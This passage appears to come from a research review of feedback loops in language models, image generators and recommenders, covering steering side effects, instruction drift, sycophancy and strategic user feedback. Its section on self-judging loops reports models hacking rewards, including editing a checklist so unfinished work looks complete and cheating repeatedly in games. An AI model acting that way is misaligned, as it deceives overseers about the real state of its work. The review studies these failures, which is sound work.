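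Steering's side effects are hard to predict from the vectors alone. Steering one model toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity score between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict these opposite effects. Ong and colleagues estimated how the effect of steering would propagate through later layers, and correctly predicted the direction of 68 to 78% of the major side effects they flagged.

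The examples used to build a steering vector can also cause unwanted changes. Xenos and colleagues built vectors for ten concepts from examples spread across topics, then rebuilt them with about 90% of the examples on one topic. The skewed vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction of that topic, and their steering quality score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, even though no example was mislabeled. This is the same problem as in the Chile example, and it supports the prediction that honest but unrepresentative feedback shifts the subject.

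Their remedy compares the wanted concept with several others and discards directions along which the others also vary. With the same skewed examples, it scored 0.543 without the researchers specifying which topic to remove. But it needs labelled examples of other concepts, which one user's feedback may not provide.

### Fixed pushes and target levels

Part of the damage comes from pushing activations that are already where they should be. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares a fixed push with a rule that moves an activation to a target level only if it falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the target is 0.7. Under the rule, an activation at 0.2 moves to 0.7, and one at 0.8 doesn't move. A fixed push of 0.5 would raise the second to 1.3.

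In conversations of five and ten turns, the fixed push made the model repeat itself heavily, both within and across replies. The target rule caused much less repetition and still maintained the wanted trait. *Model vs. User* (2026) uses a gradual version, which shrinks the push at each turn as the activation points further in the wanted direction.

These results are strong evidence that too much steering damages text and that even moderate steering changes behaviour nobody asked to change. The evidence for overshoot in the strict sense is weaker, because none of these experiments compared steered outputs with the most extreme output a user had approved. Researchers could run a simple version of that test on UPSHIFT's data by checking whether, for a user who asks for brevity, steered answers are shorter than the shortest final reply that user had accepted on a comparable question. Most of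 the measurements come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the size of the side effects in the largest current models is uncertain.

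## Language models that keep feedback in their context

Most people steer a chatbot by typing a comment such as "shorter, please" or "I meant the other meeting". The context then contains the faulty answer, the comment, any praise and, in some chatbots, a profile of the user compiled from earlier chats.

The Rocchio update and RM3 are formulas in which a designer sets the weight of the original query. In a conversation, the model computes how much weight to give each earlier passage every time it generates a word, and nobody sets a minimum for the original request. If 20 exchanges of 300 words each follow a 20-word opening instruction, the instruction is about 0.3% of the text. Training gives instructions far more influence than their length would suggest, but it doesn't guarantee that influence.

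In an example from *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), a user asked that every reply begin with the letter r. An ordinary model complied in the first turn but not in the fourth or the tenth, by which time its own replies had added thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) after the instruction. A system that stored the instruction separately and repeated it in every prompt also failed in the fourth turn but complied in the tenth.

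Accumulated text can change a model's answers even when nobody is giving feedback. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5's stated positions shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%. Reading had a smaller effect. Grok 4, the most affected model, shifted on 27.2% of political questions after reading long political texts. These results show how far ordinary text can move a model without any rule for updating its answers. Such a shift isn't necessarily drift, because the new answer may be better and still meet the request.

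### The first instruction after many turns

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations, using constraints from real chats such as "Don't use any pronouns." When the user gave one constraint at the start, the share of replies that obeyed it fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. The drop was 38% with three constraints at the start and 63% when the user added the three one at a time. Part of the 63% drop arises because the first reply had only one constraint to break and the last had three. With a single constraint, the drop for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, was no more than 12%.

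Other recent models do better still. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a test that states a constraint, fills the conversation with other topics, and then checks whether the model still applies it. DeepSeek-v4-Flash kept a perfect or near-perfect score throughout, and most of the others stayed at roughly 90 to 96% without a steady decline. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, losing 10 points by the final turn. Many of the models in SEQUOR were small, which may explain some of the difference.

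A model can also break a constraint that it can still restate. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints. Over six turns, a scripted user pressed for improvements with requests such as "Make it more novel." On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence averaged 3.77 for proposals written in one turn and 3.45 for those written under pressure. Just before the final turn, the models still restated the brief with about 97% accuracy.

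The estimated frequency of these failures depends heavily on who judges them. GPT-5.4 stretched or broke a constraint in 7.9% of pressured runs with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and in 42.1% with GPT-5.4 itself as the judge. Human raters, who scored a sample from all the models, found an outright violation in 7.7% of single-turn proposals and 36.6% of pressured ones.

This is drift, because the feedback made the proposals fit the brief less well. It also resembles overshoot, because the score for needless complexity rose from 0.16 to 1.65 out of 4, and complexity kept growing after adherence levelled off at the second turn. But we can't measure overshoot here, because the scripted user never approved a particular level of complexity.

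*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) found a similar gap in 816 constraint problems. Detailed feedback about contradictions almost eliminated them from the system's record of the problem. In 98 to 100% of the remaining errors, the answer broke an earlier commitment even though the record was consistent.

### Drift that levels off, and reminders

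In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had three open models play customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations. At each turn, they compared each model's next-word probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which they used as the reference for a model that stays on its goal. The difference fluctuated around a steady level instead of growing.

Dongre and colleagues infer that something pulls a straying model back, because large differences tended to shrink at the next turn. Random variation around a fixed level would produce the same pattern, so it is safer to conclude that errors did not accumulate. The steady level was not a good one either, since another model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal averaged only 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5.

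Restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns raised those ratings to between 3.3 and 3.4. It also reduced the models' difference from GPT-4.1, by 6 to 12% in one of the paper's tables and by 16 to 42% in another. Because these figures conflict, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Other tests give less reason to think that reminders work because of their content. In *ContextEcho* (2026), a reminder of about 78 tokens, inserted once into a long coding session, raised compliance with strict format rules by 8.1 percentage points. A placebo with the same structure, but without the reminder of the model's identity, raised compliance just as much. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared repeating a full character description with a general reminder to stay in character. The full description did slightly better overall, but the advantage was not significant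 within either of the two groups tested.

In Kruthof's experiment, pausing twice to review the brief helped only some models, and the proposals still became too complex. This fits the finding that the models could already recall the constraints. A reminder can restore an instruction that has lost influence, but it doesn't resolve a conflict between that instruction and the user's latest demand.

### When the history contradicts the instruction

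A model's own earlier replies can influence it more than anything the user says. *Technical Report* (2025) describes a simulated stock-trading job in which the developer's standing instructions give the model a goal and later messages push it toward a competing one. Every model tested showed some drift, and GPT-4o mini drifted at every conversation length.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, which kept to the goal of maximising profit for 30 steps with hardly any drift. The researchers then had the new models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. The instructions were the same, but Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal, and only GPT-5.1 was also reliable across the other tests.

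In another test, the researchers rewrote the standing instructions after 15 steps to give the model the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while a version of Claude that reasons before answering switched to the new one. An anchor that follows the user's changing aims, like the one in the search sessions studied by Levine and colleagues, therefore isn't enough if the model copies its own earlier behaviour.

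A long history can still weaken steering that is applied to the activations at every token. *DIAL* (2026) reports that one such method, trained only on single replies, weakened over a ten-turn conversation and scored 0.75 at the tenth turn. When the researchers added earlier, unrelated turns to half of the training requests, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation.

### Sycophancy from conversations and profiles

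Personal information in the context can also make a model more sycophantic. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave these conversations to several models as context for new questions.

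They measured two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery. To test it, they adapted ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases where the community had said yes. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

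The table shows how often each model was sycophantic without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, when it received the student's conversations or a memory profile distilled from them.

| Model | Rate without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
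| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations behind it. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information. Llama 4 Scout may have been an exception because it was bad at building profiles. Its result for conversations is also less certain, because the researchers had to discard 38% of them after the model produced nonsense. GPT 5.1 shows that personal context doesn't always increase agreement, though it was already sycophantic in 41% of cases without that context.

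Some of the effect did not depend on the user. Unrelated conversations of similar length, about facts and writing tasks, also increased agreement, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout.

The second kind, perspective sycophancy, is a tendency to mirror the user's point of view. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated from 1 to 4 how closely the explanation matched their own politics. Adding the students' conversations to the context made no significant difference on average. Ratings rose only where the model could infer the student's views from the conversations, and they rose by about a quarter to half a point when the inference was very accurate.

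The increase in agreement is a form of drift, because someone who asks "Was I wrong?" is asking for a judgement, and the context makes an honest one less likely. Perspective sycophancy is harder to classify, because a policy that suits the student's politics can still be a good answer. It would count as narrowing if the model stopped offering policies from other viewpoints, but the study did not measure variety. Neither result shows drift building up from turn to turn, because the researchers compared replies with and without a finished conversation in the context.

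### Separating the profile from the conversation

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, varied the profile and the conversation separately. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree with a particular fictional user, and sent them to 14 models under 13 conditions. They counted only inappropriate agreement, in which the model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

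| Text placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of the same user | +6.97 |
| The same profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The same profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with a fictional user, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

A profile of a different user had little effect on agreement, so it matters whether the profile fits the person asking. Conversation, however, increased agreement even when it came from someone else. The profile's effect shrank when 32,000 tokens separated it from the message, which suggests that inserting a profile just before each question is riskier than leaving it at the start of a long chat.

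The profile increased agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Without any added context, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% when users signalled in their message that they did not want to hear disagreement, and 14.0% when they signalled that they were open to it.

These results also show drift, but they aren't evidence about narrowing. As in the study by Jain and colleagues, each model gave one reply to a fixed context. Unrelated text increased agreement in three of the models Jain and colleagues tested but slightly reduced it here. The unrelated text here was about maths, science and coding, so the effect may depend on the kind of conversation as well as its length. The users in this experiment were fictional, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often deployed chatbots agree inappropriately.

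Memory can carry the problem into later sessions. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that a user with a saved profile doesn't have to restate a belief for it to influence an answer. *PersistBench* (2026) describes cases where models gave biased answers to objective questions because a memory recorded the user's strong belief, sense of identity or claim to expertise.

### Models that judge their own output

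Some systems have a model criticise and revise its own work without user feedback. This is the closest match to pseudo-relevance feedback, because the same system produces the material and evaluates it.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied such a loop with college application essays. One copy of a model, the judge, scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and another copy, the author, rewrote it. The loop ran for five rounds on each of 23 essays under four settings, once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4. Three people then scored each essay using the same written criteria.

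With GPT-3.5, the judge scored the revised essays much higher than people did, and the human scores fell in the last round. This is in-context reward hacking. The model's weights don't change, but it gets better at satisfying an imperfect measure of quality while real quality stalls or falls. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which human scores kept rising along with the judge's. The problem was milder with GPT-4, and human scores for its later essays improved.

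The shared history seems to have been the main cause. When the same model judged one essay at a time, without earlier drafts in its context, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the author and the judge had different numbers of earlier rounds in their contexts, even though one of them then had more history. When they had the same history, the gap was larger with three rounds than with one.

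Pan, He and colleagues describe a concurrent study, led by Alexander Pan, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging. The tweets became more engaging but also more toxic. Simulated people evaluated them, so this is weaker evidence about real readers than the essay study.

More capable models may be better at finding loopholes. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave models a task in which the only way to score well was to edit a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When it could see its score, reflect and try again within one context, it did so in 2% of runs. More capable models did so in up to 97% of runs. Because models could not score well honestly on this task, these rates are weak evidence of how often they cheat on ordinary work.

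Newer models still have the problem. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played repeated games with the earlier ones still in context. They often needed several games to find a way to cheat, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not cheat in this test. *COBALT* (2026) reports considerable reward hacking by recent models when faulty software tests gave them incorrect feedback on their code.

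These loops drift for much the same reason as pseudo-relevance feedback, which repeats the mistakes of the first search. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to prefer their own writing, and that models better at recognising their own writing prefer it more strongly. An outside check is therefore more useful than another round of self-criticism. Similarly, the search systems at the 2003 workshop often improved by using one another's results.

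### Can the user simply correct the conversation?

A person, unlike an automatic loop, can object when a conversation goes wrong, and there is good evidence that objections can work. When users in SEQUOR replaced an old constraint with a new one, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even late in the conversation.

Some of the worst results also come from simulated users who never object. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that performance fell by 39% on average when simulated users revealed a task over several turns instead of in one complete request. The models made assumptions early and did not recover from wrong ones. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) responds that the simulated users did not challenge those assumptions. A system that rewrote the users' messages to make their intentions clearer recovered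 much of the lost performance. This shows that models can use better information, but real users may not provide it.

A correction also leaves the mistake in the context. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that drift can therefore slow down but never reverse until someone clears the context. The recoveries in SEQUOR suggest that drift can reverse before then. But accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start, as one would expect if the old text still had some influence.

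The form of a correction matters too. *In-Place Feedback* reports that editing the faulty reply directly worked better than sending a follow-up message, because the model then continued from the corrected text. According to *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), models struggle to find their own errors but can often fix them when told where they are.

All of this depends on the user noticing the error, which may be getting harder. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) examined the damage models do when they edit a document repeatedly. Deleted content accounted for 70 to 73% of the damage in weaker models but only 22 to 27% in Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, where most of the rest was content the model had changed incorrectly. A reader may spot a missing section more easily than a wrong figure in a fluent paragraph.

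Correction is least likely to help with sycophancy, because the user may like the result. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people responded warmly to flattery from a computer even when they recognised it was insincere. The paper adds that these conversations are usually private, so nobody else is there to object.

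## People who give mistaken, changing or strategic feedback

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a poster of a harbour, presses "like" on bright pictures for four rounds, and then presses it on a dark one. The system receives the same signal whether they pressed the wrong button, decided that a night scene would be better, or don't care for the picture but want something different because the last few batches looked the same.

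The system should ignore the like if it was a mistake. If the user's aim has changed, the like should count for more than the earlier ones it contradicts. If the like was strategic, the user wants variety, so a batch of only dark harbours would be no more welcome than another batch of bright ones. One like isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so the system has to wait for more feedback, ask the user, or guess.

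### When the aim changes

If the user now wants a night scene, the request has changed, so a system that moves to dark pictures is following the request rather than drifting. An evaluator who still scored the pictures against the opening prompt would penalize that system and reward one that kept producing sunny harbours.

An anchor does harm in this situation. Suppose the four bright pictures had a brightness of 0.8 and the user now wants 0.2. If the system sets its target brightness by averaging all the liked pictures equally, liking one picture at 0.2 lowers the target to 0.68, and liking four lowers it to 0.5. If half the weight stays on an opening prompt that implied 0.8, liking four dark pictures lowers the target only to 0.65, and it can never fall below 0.5, however many pictures the user likes at 0.2.

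The session-search model of Levine and colleagues avoids this by moving the anchor to the user's latest query. That works when people type a new query, but someone who only presses "like" never restates the request.

The system may also give the user a new aim. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that what a recommender shows people influences what they want, and that training for long-term results favours systems that make users easier to satisfy. Most of the update rules covered so far don't train for long-term results. But a user who has seen only watercolours for six rounds may still settle for one, and asking them to restate the request would not reveal what they would have chosen from a wider range.

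### Estimating the accuracy of each mark

One way to handle mistakes and changes of aim is to estimate how far to trust each piece of feedback and let the user check the doubtful ones. Kangasrääsiö, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Modeling of Concept Drift and Errors in Relevance Feedback*, built this into a search tool for scientific articles. The tool displays keywords on a radar-like screen, and the user drags a keyword toward the centre to mark it as more relevant. The model treats each mark as follows:

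mark = relevance predicted from the keyword's features + error, where the error has variance σ²/w

All marks share the same base variance, σ², but each has its own accuracy, w. A mark with w = 0.25 has four times the variance of a mark with w = 1, so its typical error is twice as large. The model estimates all the accuracies together, and a mark that conflicts with the others gets a low w and has less influence on the results. The exception is the latest mark, which the model always treats as accurate so that a new aim has some chance of affecting the results even when earlier marks conflict with it.

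A timeline below the radar lists the user's past marks and highlights those with a low estimated accuracy. A note prompts the user to check whether the feedback is still accurate, because they may have made a mistake or since changed their mind. They can then adjust the mark, delete it, or lock it as accurate.

Kangasrääsiö and colleagues first tested the new model with a simulated user looking for one newsgroup's messages in a collection of 2,000 messages from 20 newsgroups. Roughly a tenth of the simulated marks were wrong. When the user never revised anything, the new model did no better than a simpler one that gave every mark equal weight. When the user corrected mistakes and also confirmed the correct marks that the model had highlighted, it did nearly as well as a model that was given information about which marks were right. When the user corrected mistakes but never confirmed anything,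 the new model did worse than the simpler model, which highlighted marks at random, because the new model kept highlighting the same correct mark and never reached the wrong ones. The simulated user's target stayed fixed, so these results concern only mistakes.

Eighteen students then used the tool, and the researchers analysed data from 16 of them. Each student drafted two essays, one on algorithms in robotics and one on information retrieval systems, spending 20 minutes on each and using the timeline for only one. Students rated the timeline version higher for noticing their own mistakes (3.5 against 2.9 out of 5) and for noticing feedback that was no longer right (3.6 against 3.1), but neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. They also gave, removed or confirmed feedback about twice as often with the timeline. Two experts who did not know which version each student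 had used rated the essays about the same, with average scores of 3.5 with the timeline and 3.6 without.

The interviews are more informative about changes of aim. Students said they deleted old feedback when they moved to another sub-topic, and a few locked the core keywords while they explored around them. In effect, these students were choosing their own anchor. But many saw little use in confirming that a mark was accurate, and students did so less than once per task on average, although the model's advantage in the simulation had depended on that step.

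### How noisy conversational feedback is

Users can explain what was wrong in a typed comment, so it ought to be easier to interpret than a like. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such comments in two large collections of real conversations and annotated 109 conversations turn by turn in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. More than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. People rephrased the request, pointed out an error, or asked for something the answer had left out.

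Even recognising feedback is difficult. Two annotators agreed fairly well on which messages contained it (a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but GPT-4o mini found only 36% of the feedback in these conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A system that turns comments into a stored memory or a steering vector could therefore miss many corrections and learn from remarks not meant as corrections.

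Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini answer the original requests again, once from scratch and once with the first answer and the user's complaint. A reward model, which predicts the answers people prefer, compared the two. Even with the complaint included in its input, it rated the answer that used the feedback higher in only 48% of cases in one collection. Smaller models trained on the answers that used feedback did worse on a benchmark of long, detailed requests than those trained on the answers written from scratch. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to infer unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear prompts less closely. Unlike in-session steering, training changes the weights, but the same trade-off could arise in a system that infers too much from a complaint.

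In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to use. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions, inserted errors such as swapping a cause with its effect, and asked models to improve the answers with and without feedback. They also used 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations.

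| Model and data | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, inserted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real feedback | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real feedback | 26% | 53% |

In some of the real conversations, only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem. A model acting as judge preferred that version in just 34% of these cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. Feedback may therefore have scored low in earlier work partly because the judges missed the correction.

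The results with inserted errors are stronger evidence because the researchers knew what was wrong and the automatic check for a fix agreed closely with human annotators. On real conversations that agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.24. The check also tested whether the new answer addressed the user's comment, but only one of the two versions was written with access to that comment.

The two studies are compatible if a complaint is good evidence about the answer it refers to and weaker evidence about anything else. That favours using complaints to steer the current conversation, where the next reply can fix the fault and the user can see whether it did. Complaints are a worse basis for inferring a lasting preference.

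### Letting people set the strength of steering

A system can also ask people directly how far they want it to go. Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Steerable Chatbots*, gave 14 people four versions of a chatbot built on Gemma 2 9B. Three of them used steering vectors for preferences such as budget or luxury. In one, the user moved a slider from −100 to 100. Another chose a strength before the conversation by having the user pick between pairs of sample answers. The third adjusted the strength after each message:

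new strength = old strength + (dissatisfaction in the message × direction the user seems to want)

The fourth version had no steering, so people could only type what they wanted. Participants used a different version for each of four tasks: choosing a present, planning a trip to Paris, finding a restaurant and picking recipes. They first rated their own preferences, then talked to each chatbot for about five minutes.

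| Version | Steering in the direction the user had stated | Average error in strength, in points | Correlation between replies and stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 86% | 27.8 | 0.46 |
| Sample answers | 86% | 41.4 | 0.59 |
| Learned from messages | 57% | 50.1 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Typing only | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.03 (not significant) |

The learned version was little better than chance at finding the right direction. Its rule sorts every message into one of two directions, even if the message has nothing to do with price. It also treats a wholly neutral message as one-third as dissatisfied as a wholly negative one, so the strength can change when nobody has complained.

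Many participants changed their minds during a task, but the researchers compared the chatbots with what people had said beforehand, so some of the measured error may not be error. This probably helps explain why even the slider, which people set themselves, matched their stated direction only 86% of the time.

In one session, the sample answers gave a participant a strength of −75, strongly toward budget options. He then asked for diamond studs and for "reputable or designer options". Bo and colleagues suspect that two or three rounds of sample answers were too few to find his real preference. Or he may have wanted to spend more once he was choosing a present for a friend. In either case, the stored setting conflicted with his requests, and he had to keep countering it in his messages.

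No version suited everyone, with six people preferring the slider, five the learned version and three the sample answers. Bo and colleagues report that people rated their favourite well above typing alone, but choosing each person's favourite after seeing the ratings almost guarantees a gap. Everyone also used the typing-only version first, when they had the least practice. When each version was compared with typing separately, only the one with sample answers scored significantly higher for satisfaction.

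What the students said in interviews matched how they used the timeline. They wanted to see and change what the system had inferred, and several did not want an old preference to carry over into a new conversation. These 14 short sessions are among the most direct evidence on how people control steering, but they can't show how often people give mistaken feedback over a long session.

### Feedback meant to change later results

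The best evidence on strategic feedback comes from recommender systems. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, researchers built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657 of them. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip each song. The player chose songs at random and ignored all feedback, so any difference between groups had to come from the different things the researchers had told them.

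Before the second session, some people learned that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second group 6.4. People who expected personal recommendations at the end gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who believed the study was about the public's taste in music. They also skipped more songs within the first five seconds, apparently giving up some enjoyment to provide more information.

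These results show that feedback depends on what people believe about the system. They don't show that the feedback was false, since a person who presses "like" more often may still press it only for songs they enjoy. The survey after the experiment has clearer cases, such as a participant who hated a Blink-182 song but pressed "like" to get more punk. About 47% of participants described strategic behaviour on the services they normally use, but ChatGPT classified those answers, and the figure varied widely between its ten attempts.

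For *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023), Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata surveyed 100 American TikTok users and found that around 60% took deliberate steps to shape their feeds. About 30% said they would watch different things if the app had a private mode. Some of them wanted to explore, or to watch videos they enjoyed without filling their feeds with more of the same.

In the paper's theoretical model, this can distort what a platform learns. In the main example, a majority and a minority both enjoy most mainstream videos, but each group also has its own kind of video, which the other group doesn't like at all. The platform first observes what people choose, then recommends one kind of video to each person, taking their behaviour at face value.

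Suppose minority users would enjoy 90% of mainstream videos and 90% of their own group's videos. If they care enough about later recommendations, their best strategy is to watch everything from their own group, including the 10% they dislike, and nothing from the mainstream. The majority has no reason to change its behaviour. The minority's tastes then appear narrower and stronger to the platform than they are. Haupt and colleagues prove, for a population with two types of user, that each member of the exaggerating group would do at least as well if the other members behaved sincerely. This happens even though the platform in the model has the same goal as its users.

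People steering a generator may have a similar reason to exaggerate. If a chatbot makes only half of each requested change, a user who wants an answer 100 words shorter will learn to ask for 200. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* shows that data from strategic users are a poor guide to how they would behave under another algorithm. If the developer later fixes the chatbot to make the full change, for example, a stored preference for "200 words shorter" will make every answer too short.

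*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most people will choose what they like best and that strategic behaviour will be "relatively limited". The music experiment is evidence against this for recommenders, but the question is still open for generators. There is no evidence yet from a direct test, which would change what people believe about how a chatbot or image generator uses their feedback and then compare their ratings of identical outputs.

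### Self-direction and false ratings

Strategic feedback is often a reasonable way to use a crude control. The listener's like for the Blink-182 song was a false report about that song, but it accurately indicated what to play next. A TikTok user in the survey by Haupt and colleagues liked animal videos and comedy to get away from darker material for a while. Neither person harmed anyone else by misleading them, and both knew better than the system what they wanted to hear or see.

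This applies even more to in-session steering, where people give feedback only to change the next output. The participant who selected several images so that APPO would combine their best parts was using the tool as well as it allowed. A system that tried to detect and discard insincere feedback would take control away from people like this participant, and would often misidentify them.

Organised false ratings become worthwhile when feedback alters what other people receive. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) points out that many recommenders estimate one person's preferences partly from other people's ratings. Suppose an item has ten honest ratings that average 2 out of 5. Ten false ratings of 5 raise the average to 3.5. If the item had 1,000 honest ratings with the same average, the ten false ones would raise it only to 2.03, so new and obscure items are the easiest to distort. *Modeling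 Recommender Ecosystems* notes that people may also give false answers to questions about their preferences to help or harm whoever supplies the items.

Coordinated ratings can be legitimate. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* uses game theory to study users who act together to promote content that a recommender suppresses, which they do in response to the belief that platforms hide posts by marginalised people. Their campaign may look much like one run by a seller with fake accounts, but they are real users who want to see the content, while the seller is inventing demand. A rule that treats every sudden burst of similar ratings as fraud would block both.

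### Who can be harmed

When feedback affects only one session, most of the harm falls on the person who gave it. A mistaken like may waste a few rounds, and starting again removes its effect. Other people can still be harmed by what the user does with the output. If a chatbot has learned to agree with someone describing a family quarrel, its advice may hurt the relatives on the other side. Some people also use gradual feedback to seek outputs that a provider disallows.

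If the system saves feedback to an account, a small error can last for months and affect anyone else who uses the account. One participant in the music study avoided linking accounts because other people might "poison" the recommendations. Another worried about friends searching for music on the participant's phone, and several kept separate accounts or used private browsing. A chatbot's memory has the same weakness. If a parent asks for explanations simple enough for a seven-year-old, the chatbot may later answer a question about a mortgage at the same level. The evidence on shared and contaminated accounts comes from people's descriptions of music and video services. Nobody has measured how often chatbot memories contain feedback that was mistaken, outdated or from somebody else.

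Feedback that affects all users can harm people who never gave any. A provider could cause this without retraining by averaging many users' steering vectors and making the result the default. Even honest feedback becomes a problem when it is applied to everyone. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The correction helps this user but shouldn't apply to everyone who wants pasta. When the researchers had a model decide which real feedback should apply to all users asking the same question, it accepted only 47.9%. A human reviewer checked 165 of the decisions and agreed with 86%.

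Pooling praise carries a different risk, even if every compliment is sincere. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than prompts chosen at random. A provider that promoted whatever users praised could therefore make its default answers worse for everyone.

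## Safeguards for a feedback session

A feedback loop needs protections that work even when the system can't distinguish a mistaken like from a change in what the user wants. One possible design combines eight of them. Researchers have tested several separately, but no one has published a test of all eight together.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Where researchers have tested it |
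|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original request in force | Drift | Resists a real change of aim | Language models |
| Let the user mark a new aim | An outdated anchor | An extra step that people may skip | Search; language models with simulated users |
| Cap the distance from the unsteered output | Overshoot, damaged text | Blocks some large changes that users want | Generators, but only within a single output |
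| Reserve some candidates for exploration | Narrowing | Fewer candidates that follow known preferences | Image generators with simulated users |
| Let feedback expire, and let the user undo it | Mistaken or outdated feedback | Can remove a correction that worked | Undo in search; expiry not by itself |
| Use a judge that does not see the feedback | Drift that the user doesn't notice | Extra computation, and the judge's own errors | Search; parts of it in language models |
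| Keep safety and accuracy out of reach of feedback | Sycophancy, harmful outputs | Denies users some things they want | Not as part of a feedback loop |
| Ask before saving anything | Errors that outlast the session | Interruptions | Not at all |

### Keeping the request in force

At the start of a session, the system stores the user's request word for word. In every round, it includes the request in the model's input next to the latest feedback, because an instruction that appears only once can lose its effect. *DIAL* includes a test in which a model had to bring a particular concept into its replies over ten turns. At the tenth turn, the model scored 0.25 out of 2 when the instruction had appeared only in the first turn, and 1.34 when it had appeared in every turn.

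A single reminder after a mistake is less dependable. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model kept a running count over 200 steps while extra text disrupted it. After the first mistake, the researchers gave it the correct count once. In 5 of the 15 runs they could analyse, the reminder had no visible effect and the model continued from its own wrong number. Giving the correct count at every step worked better than inserting neutral text of the same length, so the benefit did not come from the interruption alone.

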